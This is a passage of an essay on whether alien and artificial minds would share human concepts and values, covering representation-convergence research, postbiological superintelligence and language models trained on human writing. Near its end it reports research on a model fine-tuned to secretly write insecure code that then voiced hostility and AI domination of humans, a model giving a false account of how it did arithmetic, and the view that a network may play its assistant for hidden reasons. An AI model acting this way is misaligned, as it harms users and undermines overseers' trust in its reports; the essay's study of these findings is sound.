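Human history suggests that evolved motives leave a lot of room for different values. Some societies have practised infanticide, and many have kept slaves. Powell and the philosopher Allen Buchanan argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that evolution left people inclined to favour their own group and be hostile to others, but that under good conditions people can step back from their norms and criticise them, as they did when they abolished slavery. If one species can go from defending slavery to condemning it without any great change in its genes, knowing an alien's evolved motives would not be enough to know its values. Those values could have moved towards modern human ones or a long way in the other direction.

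Two species with the same kinds of motives may still have no goals in common. A human mother and an alien mother may both love their children fiercely, but each loves her own. If only one habitable planet is left, this similarity will help them understand each other's position, but it will also make them fight harder for the planet.

How close alien motives are to ours therefore depends on how generally we describe them. Most aliens that evolved in societies are probably fairly close to humans in avoiding injury, looking after some group and resenting cheats. Evolution gives us much less basis for predicting which group they look after, what they count as cheating and what they would do with more power. In Yudkowsky's story, for example, the Babyeaters are distressed to learn that humans let their children live, and hope to persuade humans to do what Babyeaters consider right.

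## Whether minds that learn about the same world come to represent it alike

Aliens with values as strange as the Babyeaters' would still live in a universe with stars, gravity and heat, and they would have to learn many of the same facts as humans to build spaceships. They might organise those facts quite differently, though, with no concepts that match the human concepts of a star or temperature. Nobody can compare alien representations with human ones yet, but researchers can look inside separately trained artificial neural networks to see whether they represent the world in the same way.

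### Details that fade with distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects very different minds to share many concepts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to things far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. He also claims that these summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. Together these claims make up the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

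A gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and each molecule's position and velocity take six numbers to specify. But someone who wants to know whether a container of air will burst needs only the pressure inside it, and someone about to pick it up needs only the temperature.

The details stop mattering because each molecule collides with others several billion times a second, and every collision magnifies any small error in predicting where the molecules will go. The collisions don't change the number of molecules or their total energy. In a sealed, rigid, insulated box, those two numbers and the volume determine the temperature and pressure.

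The general result is the *Telephone Theorem*, which takes its name from the game in which children whisper a message along a line. Suppose X<sub>0</sub> is the state of the system, and X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> and so on are the states of things farther and farther along a chain, each affected only by the one before. Write I(X<sub>0</sub>; X<sub>n</sub>) for the amount of information that the nth thing carries about the system. This amount can never rise along the chain:

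I(X<sub>0</sub>; X<sub>n+1</sub>) ≤ I(X<sub>0</sub>; X<sub>n</sub>)

It can't fall below zero either, so it has to level off. According to *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, anything the interactions do not pass on perfectly eventually disappears. If each child mishears a yes-or-no message 1% of the time, the nth child has the right answer with probability ½(1 + 0.98<sup>n</sup>). That is 91% for the tenth child, 57% for the hundredth, and almost no better than chance for the five-hundredth. A message that every child repeats perfectly survives however long the line is.

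Another sign of a good summary is that you can get it from many different places. Wentworth's example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a turning gear. You can measure how fast the whole gear is rotating from any small patch of its metal, and that speed predicts how every other patch will move. An alien and a human could examine different parts of the gear and arrive at the same speed.

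A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* defends the hypothesis by arguing that information at a distance is more a property of the universe than of the observer. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), which also discusses pressure, objects that which abstractions are natural depends on the observer's goals. Someone might, for instance, care about one molecule and not about the gas as a whole. But caring about the molecule would not help her predict where it will be in an hour. She could say only that it will be somewhere in the box, probably moving at a speed typical for that temperature.

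The observer's size and speed seem to matter more than her goals. A creature that lived for a billionth of a second among the molecules would have no use for pressure, and would do better to track the few molecules about to hit it. "Far away" means something different for such a creature. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for aliens who live at roughly human scales of size and time.

Even for them, the theorem shows only which information survives, not that a brain or a network will find the short summary, or that two learners with different senses will find the same one.

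### Networks that see and networks that read

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that AI networks are converging on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know real objects only by their shadows. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either should come to represent the objects behind them in the same way.

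To test this, they took pictures from Wikipedia along with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and calculated a *mutual nearest-neighbour score* for each pairing of models:

1. Take one picture and find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly.
2. Take that picture's caption and find the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly.
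3. Count how many items are on both lists, and divide by ten.
4. Do this for every item and take the average.

Suppose the picture shows a zebra. The vision model's list might include a horse, a donkey and a pedestrian crossing, while the language model's list includes a horse, a lion and a safari park. Only the horse counts towards the score, because it is on both lists. If the lists match for every item, the score is 1. The test used 1,024 items, so two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

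The better a language model was at predicting text, the higher it tended to score with the vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same, about 16 times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

They also compared 78 vision models with one another. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more.

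Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The last resembles Minsky's argument that evolution on any planet would find the same simple ideas. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) emphasizes the variety of tasks most, and argues that convergence can occur even when energy or computing power is limited, as long as the tasks together cover the structure of the data.

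There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world. Some networks learn by working out which things tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity they assign to events a and b ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose there is lightning in 1% of minutes, thunder in 1%, and both in 0.5%. Unrelated events that common would coincide in only 0.01% of minutes, so lightning and thunder coincide 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is about 3.9. An alien who has other names for them and senses them through other organs would get the same 3.9.

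The argument works only if each kind of event produces a distinct observation for every observer. A deaf alien who could not detect thunder in any other way would have no number for it. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. More detailed captions raised the scores, as one would expect if short captions left out part of what the pictures show.

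### Translating without a dictionary

A stronger test is to translate one network's representations into another's without knowing which items correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Two such models usually produce completely different lists for the same sentence.

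The researchers gave their program a million embeddings from each of two models, with no sentence appearing in both sets. The program learned to translate between the models' embeddings under three main constraints. A second network should be unable to distinguish the translations from genuine embeddings. Translating an embedding there and back should return the original. Embeddings that were similar before translation should stay similar.

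To check the results, the researchers translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the right match among 8,192 candidates. For translations between IBM's Granite model and Google's GTR, the closest candidate was the right one 99% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, the label-free method that Kawakita and colleagues used on colours, almost never ranked the right candidate first for this pair, even though its task was easier.

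The translators were trained on Wikipedia text and search queries, and they were less accurate on unfamiliar material. On medical records, their accuracy fell to 1% for some pairs of models. Accuracy was also low, at 0 to 35% depending on the other model, when translating into the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Some of the easiest successes are weak evidence of convergence, because a few of the models were built from the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings already matched without translation.

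Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks that learned from the same type of data with the same kind of objective. The result is impressive within that limit, and it suggests that people might one day decipher an alien archive without any translated text to start from. But humans wrote all the texts in their main test, and a human archive and an alien one would have much less in common than two samples of Wikipedia.

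### What survived re-testing

Later work has weakened the original evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures rise by chance when embeddings have many dimensions relative to the number of items, and in this test some had eight times as many dimensions as items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks offer 900 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two ten-layer networks.

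To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times. This shows what score a given pair of networks would get by chance. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold that chance scores would rarely reach.

After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly lost their upward trend. For one of these, linear CKA, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations become more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

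You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each network, they connected all 1,024 items using the set of links with the shortest total length, then checked which links each pair of networks had in common. Pairs that agreed more about neighbours also tended to agree more about these links, with a correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs, and the agreement generally grew with the size of the networks.

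The score fell when the lengths of the links also had to match. Under a moderately strict rule, which gives a link about 39% of its full value if its two lengths differ by 10%, the score dropped to 35% of its original level. The advantage of larger networks also faded, which is more telling because a stricter rule is bound to lower the score.

The most serious challenge comes from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), who point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. A photograph of a sports car might have another car as its neighbour simply because the collection contains only a few cars. In a larger collection, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car facing the same way, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in the language model may be a caption about the same make of car. Both neighbours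 are reasonable, but they no longer match.

They enlarged the collection to 15 million items and kept the lists at ten. The score for one pair of models, a vision model and a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means the lists shared fewer than one item in a hundred. Scores between two vision models or between two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection does not by itself explain the drop. The picture-text score held steady if the lists grew with the collection, but then each list contained the nearest 150,000 items.

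In the same study, recent language models did not continue the upward trend when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Longer captions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick, for example, perceives its surroundings through warmth, and a bat through echoes.

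Their criticism also applies to You and colleagues' result, which used the original 1,024 items. So vision and language models share a rough map of the world, with animals in one region and vehicles in another, and stronger models have tended to share more of it. But the evidence that they are approaching one complete representation is poor. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) acknowledges that even researchers who think networks are converging do not agree on what they are converging on.

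### Comparisons with brains and human judgements

Networks might form similar representations for reasons that have nothing to do with natural minds, so comparing them with brains is useful. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) trained a vision network to recognise objects and used it to predict how neurons in macaques would respond to pictures. It accounted for nearly half of the predictable variation in responses in the inferior temporal cortex, although nobody had designed it to imitate neurons.

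The reported results are even stronger for language. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that the best language models predicted almost all of the predictable variation in people's brain activity in one set of recordings. But Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed that such scores can mislead. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly split the recordings into one group for fitting the model and another for testing it, a program can score well from this resemblance alone.

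*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies to test Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. If greater size and ability push networks towards a representation of reality, and brains have such a representation too, then larger and more capable networks should match brains more closely. The review concludes that the studies broadly support this prediction, but that conclusion can only be as reliable as the brain scores in them.

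The evidence from similarity judgements is more mixed. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-4's arrangement of colours is very close to the human one. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) compared networks with people who had picked the odd one out of three photographs of objects. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model could predict only about 67% of their choices, while guessing would predict 33%. Larger networks were hardly any closer to people than smaller ones. A network's training data and the task it was trained on made much more difference.

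### A workspace in language models

Two minds may also resemble each other in how they use their representations. According to global workspace theory, most of what a human brain does is unconscious and specialised, but a small selection of information becomes available to the whole system. A driver can steer without thinking about it, but if she sees a child step into the road, she can describe the child, plan how to avoid him and remember him later. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar workspace in language models.

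Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how much each internal pattern affects the words a model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that these patterns resemble the human workspace because the model can report them and use them flexibly in deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing goes on without them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory for human brains, write in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the patterns occur in a band of the network's middle layers.

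The model can unsurprisingly report these patterns, since the tool selects them by their effect on words. More interestingly, the same patterns play a part in reasoning. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, points out that this resemblance in function does not establish whether the model has experiences.

If any mind with many specialised parts needs somewhere to combine their results, intelligent aliens would probably have a workspace too. But language models learn by predicting what people write, and people mostly write about things they are conscious of. A language model might therefore develop a workspace because human text comes from minds that have one. Researchers could test this by looking for the same structure in a network never trained on language, such as one that controls a robot. They would need a version of the tool that tracks effects on actions instead of words.

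### The common source

The same doubt applies to nearly all of this evidence. Two networks may agree because they both discovered how the world is organised, or because they both learned from things that humans made, just as two students may give the same answers in a history exam because they read the same textbook. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is "expected from overlapping internet data".

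Pictures and captions are not independent sources either. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from both photographs and language models, but the language models learned from text written by people who could see. A language model can learn from such text that orange is closer to red than to blue, just as someone blind from birth can learn it from conversation. The photographs come from cameras designed for human vision, and they show what people thought worth photographing.

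The networks also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many AI researchers are trying to imitate human abilities, and that some designs suit the available computer chips better than others. Both could make networks more alike, and more like humans, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Shared mistakes can suggest that models learned from the same sources. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. This does not prove that the errors came from shared data, because some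 wrong answers are tempting to anyone, but convergence on reality would not by itself explain why models make the same mistakes.

Other experiments suggest that the similarity comes from the world itself. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe natural scenes using as few active elements as possible. The program had no labels or text, yet it developed edge detectors much like those in the visual cortex of mammals. Edges are useful for describing almost any scene of solid objects, so an alien with eyes might well have edge detectors too, though this would not mean that it shared concepts such as "chair" with us.

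Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty scientific networks that had learned about molecules, materials and proteins. Some received molecules as strings of letters and others as atoms in three-dimensional space, but they represented the same molecules in similar ways. Among the networks that modeled the forces between atoms, the better ones had more similar representations. The networks were not learning how people talk about the world, but humans still chose which molecules to include and supplied the theory behind many of the simulations used as training data. For structures very unlike those they had learned from, most of the networks produced representations that carried little information.

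The monkey recordings only partly distinguish between the explanations. Macaques did not get their representations from the internet. But the network whose representations matched theirs had learned from computer-generated images of objects that people had chosen and labelled, and macaques and humans inherited similar eyes from a common ancestor.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could send out robots to collect sonar recordings without anyone choosing what was interesting, train networks of several designs on them, and compare the results with networks trained on photographs of other places. If networks agree because they learn about the same world, they should still agree about anything both senses can detect, but if the agreement comes from human data, most of it should disappear. Training some networks in a simulated world with different physics would also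 help, because those networks should disagree with the rest.

Networks that predict the effects of actions would suit this kind of test, since a robot can learn from its own movements. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether such networks also converge, and notes that researchers have hardly explored the question.

### Aliens with other senses

An alien that navigated by sonar could detect the shape, distance and hardness of a tomato but not its colour. However intelligent the alien was, its representation of tomatoes could therefore match the human one only in part. Human senses also overlap only in part, since touch conveys the shape of a ball but not its colour.

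Even where two senses carry the same information, a mind may have to learn how they correspond. In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported on children who had been blind from birth until surgeons gave them sight. After feeling an object, the children could pick it out by eye from two objects only 58% of the time, not much better than guessing. Those who were retested after some experience of seeing did much better. A human and an alien with sonar might similarly need practice together before either could tell which of the other's concepts meant "round".

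Instruments make a species' own senses matter less. Humans can't see radio waves or feel magnetic fields, but they have detectors for both. Any civilisation that builds a superintelligence must be able to make precise machines, so it has probably studied electricity, heat and the properties of materials. Its scientists would have good reason to represent temperature, electric charge and the chemical elements much as human scientists do. Anyone who classified the elements very differently, for example, would find it hard to predict their reactions.

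Everyday categories are less certain to be shared. Humans distinguish cups from bowls partly because of how human hands and mouths work, and an alien that absorbed water through its skin might see no reason to. It could still learn the distinction by studying people, just as it could learn where national borders are. A border helps predict where travellers will have to show their passports, even if it makes no difference to the rock beneath it.

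An alien superintelligence might in this way come to represent human pain or embarrassment very accurately without ever feeling either, and without caring whether humans do. Human and alien astronomers could agree exactly on a comet's path even if the aliens wanted it to hit the Earth and the humans did not.

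## How a civilisation's superintelligence could take after its makers

An alien superintelligence could have its makers' motives, their way of thinking, both or neither, depending on how they built it. They might copy their own brains, borrow the design of those brains, train a network on everything they had written, or leave a machine to learn by trial and error with little guidance. Some writers think nearly every civilisation that survives long enough builds a superintelligence in one of these ways. If so, any alien minds humans come across are more likely to be machines than the beings who built them.

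### The postbiological universe

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, thinks that most of the intelligence in the universe may no longer be flesh and blood. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, calls this a *postbiological* universe and argues for it from three premises:

1. The oldest civilisations could be billions of years old. Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have formed about a billion years after the Big Bang. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, the first intelligent species appeared over seven billion years ago.
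2. A technological civilisation lasts more than a hundred years, and probably much longer.
3. Culture changes far faster than bodies do, so a civilisation only a few thousand years older than ours would probably have made artificial minds that surpass biological ones.

The philosopher Susan Schneider came to a similar view when NASA asked her to speak about alien minds. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA* (2015), she calls humans "galactic babies" and expects the most advanced civilisations to be superintelligent AI, if they survived their own technology. Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020) gives her reasons for expecting machines. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. A machine also isn't limited to the size of a skull. It can spread across a planet, keep backups of itself and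 survive a journey between stars.

Dick's second premise rests on a single case. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so we know only that a civilisation can last that long. Dick cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 70% chance of surviving another five centuries.

Even if most civilisations die young, most of those in existence at any time could still be old. Suppose that civilisations arise at a steady rate, and that 99 in every 100 last 1,000 years while the other lasts 10 million. The number of each kind alive at any time is proportional to how many arise multiplied by how long they last. The ratio of short-lived to long-lived civilisations would therefore be 99,000 to 10,000,000, so about 99% of those in existence would be long-lived. But if no civilisation lasts more than 1,000 years, there will be no old ones, however old the stars are.

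The third premise is harder to defend. Dick admits that scholars have only a rudimentary understanding of how culture evolves on Earth, and fast cultural change need not lead to thinking machines. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarises his later answer, an "intelligence principle" that cultures are driven mainly to accumulate and pass on knowledge. A culture that cared more about its traditions, or feared its own inventions, might ban such machines. The ban would have to hold for a very long time. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each century, it would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. The chance of failure might fall over time, however, if the civilisation got better at enforcing its ban.

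Schneider and Mandik, in *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, ask how people with only human-level intelligence could create anything more intelligent than themselves. They add that doing more operations, or doing them faster, may not amount to a better kind of thinking. The first worry is not decisive, because natural selection produced human intelligence without having any itself. The second is more serious, since nobody has shown how far good thinking depends on speed.

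Even if Dick and Schneider are right, we learn very little about what the minds are like by calling them "postbiological". Schneider prefers the term to "artificial" because it also covers a living brain with engineered neurons and a computer made of biological material. To be more specific, we have to ask how the makers created these minds.

### Copying the makers' brains

The most direct method is *whole brain emulation*. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out how each part affects the others, and run a model of it on a computer. If they got everything right, the result would have the original brain's architecture, memories, abilities and motives. It would be about as close to its makers as a machine mind could be, though people disagree about whether it would have their experiences.

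If a civilisation copied its members' brains imperfectly, a small omission could remove a motive while leaving the intelligence intact. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky removed the optic glands, small hormone-releasing glands near the eyes, from female octopuses that were guarding their eggs. The mothers stopped guarding, started eating again and lived much longer. If an intelligent octopus-like species modelled all its neurons accurately but left out these glands, it might produce a mind as clever as its makers but with no interest in eggs. Bostrom has this general sort of failure in mind when he warns that uploading a mind could corrupt its goals.

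Humans are a long way from trying this on themselves. In 2024 a large team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Humans would also need to turn a diagram into a working copy. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet made a simulation that does everything the worm does.

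An emulation also takes after an individual rather than a species. If the aliens scan their most ambitious general, they will get a very different machine than if they scan a nurse. The insects in Chorost's novel think only as colonies, so copying one insect's brain would achieve almost nothing.

Schneider mentions Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a brain tumour has his mind uploaded and then wakes up still lying on the scanning table. The copy has his possessions and insists that it is the original. Philosophers disagree about whether such a copy is the same person, but that doesn't matter here, because the copy can be very near him in mindspace even if it is somebody else.

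Schneider and Mandik also imagine a gradual route to superintelligence. In 2025 you get an internet connection in your retina and extra circuits for working memory. By 2060 you are no longer clearly human, and unenhanced people seem intellectually disabled to you. By 2250 you run on silicon, and the only real difference between you and an ordinary AI is that you were once a natural human. On this path the makers become their superintelligence instead of building one, but its mind may have little in common with their original one.

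### Borrowing the brain's design

Engineers could also take ideas from brains without copying any particular one. Schneider's chapter *Alien Minds* treats *biologically inspired superintelligences*, or BISAs, as especially important for thinking about aliens. Brains are poor hardware, she notes, but they are working examples of intelligence, available to any civilisation that wants to build a mind. Such a civilisation can study how brains work, improve on their methods, and combine them with non-biological ones. Some of the first superintelligences could therefore be roughly modelled on brains, as today's neural networks are, and might keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction.

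In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, Schneider predicts several features of BISAs:

- Studying the brains of the species that built a BISA would give some insight into how it thinks.
- It may have representations of objects that stay the same whatever angle it sees them from.
- It would build complex thoughts out of simpler parts, much as speakers build sentences out of words.
- It may have one or more global workspaces.
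- Scientists could understand it by breaking it down into parts and asking what each part does.

She derives the second and third from the needs of evolved creatures. An animal that moves around has to recognise a predator from the side as well as from the front. A brain of limited size can have an unlimited range of thoughts only if it can recombine the same parts, so anyone who can think that the hawk is chasing the snake can also think that the snake is chasing the hawk.

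These are reasonable guesses, but the middle three features are so useful that a machine could well have them without being modelled on a brain. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, language models have something like a workspace, and their engineers did not copy it from the human brain. Finding a workspace in an alien machine would therefore tell us little about where its design came from. The first prediction is more distinctive, because it says that if a machine is a BISA, someone who knows its makers' anatomy should be able to predict its behaviour better than someone who doesn't.

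A superintelligence is much less certain to inherit its makers' goals than their ways of thinking. Engineers choose what to borrow from a mind, and they usually want its abilities. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an influential vision network based partly on what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered about the visual cortex of cats, but he had no reason to give it a cat's goals.

Engineers can copy how an animal's motivation works without copying what the animal wants. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys resembles a signal that computer scientists use to train machines. The signal measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected. The monkeys' reward was fruit juice, but designers can choose to reward a machine for anything, such as computing another digit of pi.

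Consciousness might be lost as well. In the 2015 interview Schneider thought it possible but unlikely that the universe contained intelligence without consciousness. By the Nautilus essay, first published in December 2016, she was much less sure that it was unlikely. Humans seem to need consciousness for new tasks that require attention, but an experienced driver on a familiar road can manage largely without it. Consciousness might therefore be a waste of effort for a superintelligence that had mastered everything. Engineers might also avoid making conscious machines for fear of being accused of keeping slaves.

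This argument is hard to reconcile with her prediction about workspaces. In humans, the global workspace is thought to handle new and difficult problems, and many scientists think consciousness depends on it. A superintelligence that no longer met anything new would have little use for a workspace, but it is hard to believe any mind would run out of new problems, since there will always be theorems it hasn't proved and rivals it hasn't met. If it keeps a workspace for them, the appeal to efficiency gives no reason to think it will lose consciousness.

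### When the makers are nearer to us than their machine

In contrast to Schneider's remark about goals, Bostrom argues that an AI can be far less human-like in its motives than an alien. The alien would have evolved, and Bostrom thinks one from a social species might even worry about its reputation. An AI need not share any of the motives that evolution tends to produce.

If the aliens build an AI like that, their minds may be nearer to ours than to their own machine's, as with the makers of the machine that calculates pi. Human diplomats might then find that the machine is a problem for the aliens as well as for us.

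Bostrom's claim is about what an AI *can* be like, not what aliens will build, and Goertzel's point that nobody picks an AI at random applies to aliens too. The claim matters little for a faithful emulation, whose motives are as much a product of evolution as its makers' are. It matters most where the makers pass on only a goal or a score to maximise.

A machine could also end up nearer to us than most of the species that built it. If a few dissenting Babyeaters built a superintelligence to protect children, it would share an important human value that most of their species finds appalling.

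### Training on the makers' records

The third route is the only one that anyone has seen produce minds, or something like minds, with broad abilities. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Companies then train it further to be useful and polite. Its design borrows little from the brain beyond the idea of artificial neurons, so most of what it inherits from people must come through what they wrote and how they trained it.

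A language model turns out to inherit a good deal from the people whose writing it learns from. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) collected over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games and memory tests. They trained a language model, which they called Centaur, on most of this data and tested it on participants left out of the training. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person went on to choose. The same language model without the extra training assigned about 56%, and models that psychologists had built for particular tasks assigned about 57%. These figures are geometric means, calculated from the average scores the researchers reported. So a network that had learned mostly from ordinary text could already predict people's choices nearly as well as the specialists' models.

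People also find it hard to tell such models from humans. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a slangy, introverted young person, participants chose it over the real human 73% of the time. When it had no character to play, they chose it only 36% of the time. The test measures how well a model can pass for a person in a short conversation, which is a narrow kind of resemblance.

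Language models imitate people in general better than they imitate particular individuals. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to earlier surveys. In 19 studies, they then asked the participants and their twins new questions. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. In mindspace terms, the twins were bunched too closely around the middle of the human cluster.

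That middle is also closer to some cultures than to others. Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about values with those of people in many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of about −0.7. A network trained on a civilisation's records resembles the members who wrote the most, or whose writing survived.

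An alien network would have the same bias. If only priests on some planet could write, a machine trained on the planet's records might think like a priest. It would also lack whatever nobody wrote down. Humans have written at length about grief and jealousy. A species that expressed its feelings through smell and wrote only about trade and taxes could train a machine that understood its economy well but knew little about its families.

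### Strangeness beneath the resemblance

Centaur behaves much less like a person on tasks its training did not cover. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat back as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some of the tasks with an order to give the same letter every time. A person would have obeyed, but in some cases Centaur kept predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently picked up on patterns in the sequence of answers instead of following the task.

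A model can also give a human account of a process unlike the human one. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how one of its models adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer's approximate size, another calculated that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as a schoolchild would. It had learned the explanation from people's writing and the method from being trained to get the right answer.

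In both cases the researchers could at least say what the model was doing. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models might also use *xeno-representations*, distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They distinguish these from milder kinds of strangeness, including the kind Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI describes when he calls advanced AI an "alien mind". He means that AI comes from a process very unlike biological thinking and that its abilities can't be compared with human ones on a single scale. A mind could be alien in that sense even if people could understand all its thoughts.

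Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that concepts cannot capture every way of grouping a model's internal states. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one could list all such strings in order, as Yampolskiy did with programs. But if the states can vary continuously, there are too many possible groupings for any list, so some have no description.

The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a bowl of soup, whose possible states one could also divide up in indescribable ways. What matters is whether a trained model uses any of these divisions, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is an open empirical question. (A real computer also has only finitely many states, so for actual models the problem is that the descriptions would be hopelessly long, rather than that there are none.)

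To look for xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to start with a pattern that reliably affects the model's behaviour, and only then ask whether people can say what it stands for. Researchers usually work in the opposite order, starting with a human concept, such as refusing a request, and looking for a matching pattern inside the model. They found one for refusal, and when they removed it the model refused much less often. But this method can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

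One technique might help measure how much people can translate. A network puts an internal pattern into words, and a second network tries to rebuild the pattern from the words alone. Whatever the second network cannot rebuild was lost in translation. The loss could mean that the pattern has no human equivalent, or that the first network is bad at describing things.

Some of what looks untranslatable may only be unfamiliar. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and chose ones that seemed to be missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, without needing to name them, and all four then got better at solving similar positions. Likewise, English speakers can see the difference between light and dark blue, even though English, unlike Russian, doesn't have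 separate basic words for them.

No one has yet established that a language model contains a true xeno-representation. If some models do, they would still resemble humans in behaviour while being far from them in some of their representations, so people could be badly wrong about a model in a situation where the hidden distinction mattered.

### The character and the actor

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah have suggested why systems with such odd machinery behave so much like people. According to their *persona selection model*, as Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what a character will say requires modelling that character. Later training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines it. People can then understand the assistant's beliefs and goals roughly as they understand one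 another's.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant secretly writing insecure computer code. It then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The hostility did not appear in a second experiment, which used the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a class on computer security. If training had merely taught the network to produce certain code, both versions should have had the same effect. The difference would make sense if the network had also learned what kind of person would write the code, since somebody who sabotages a customer's program is more likely to be malicious in other ways than somebody who helps a teacher.

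The persona selection model leaves open whether anything in the network besides the assistant has goals. At one extreme, the network has no goals and is like a stage on which the assistant appears. At the other is what AI researchers call the *Shoggoth* view, after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. On this view, the network itself is an agent that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. Marks and colleagues say that such an agent's psychology could be "alien or inscrutable".

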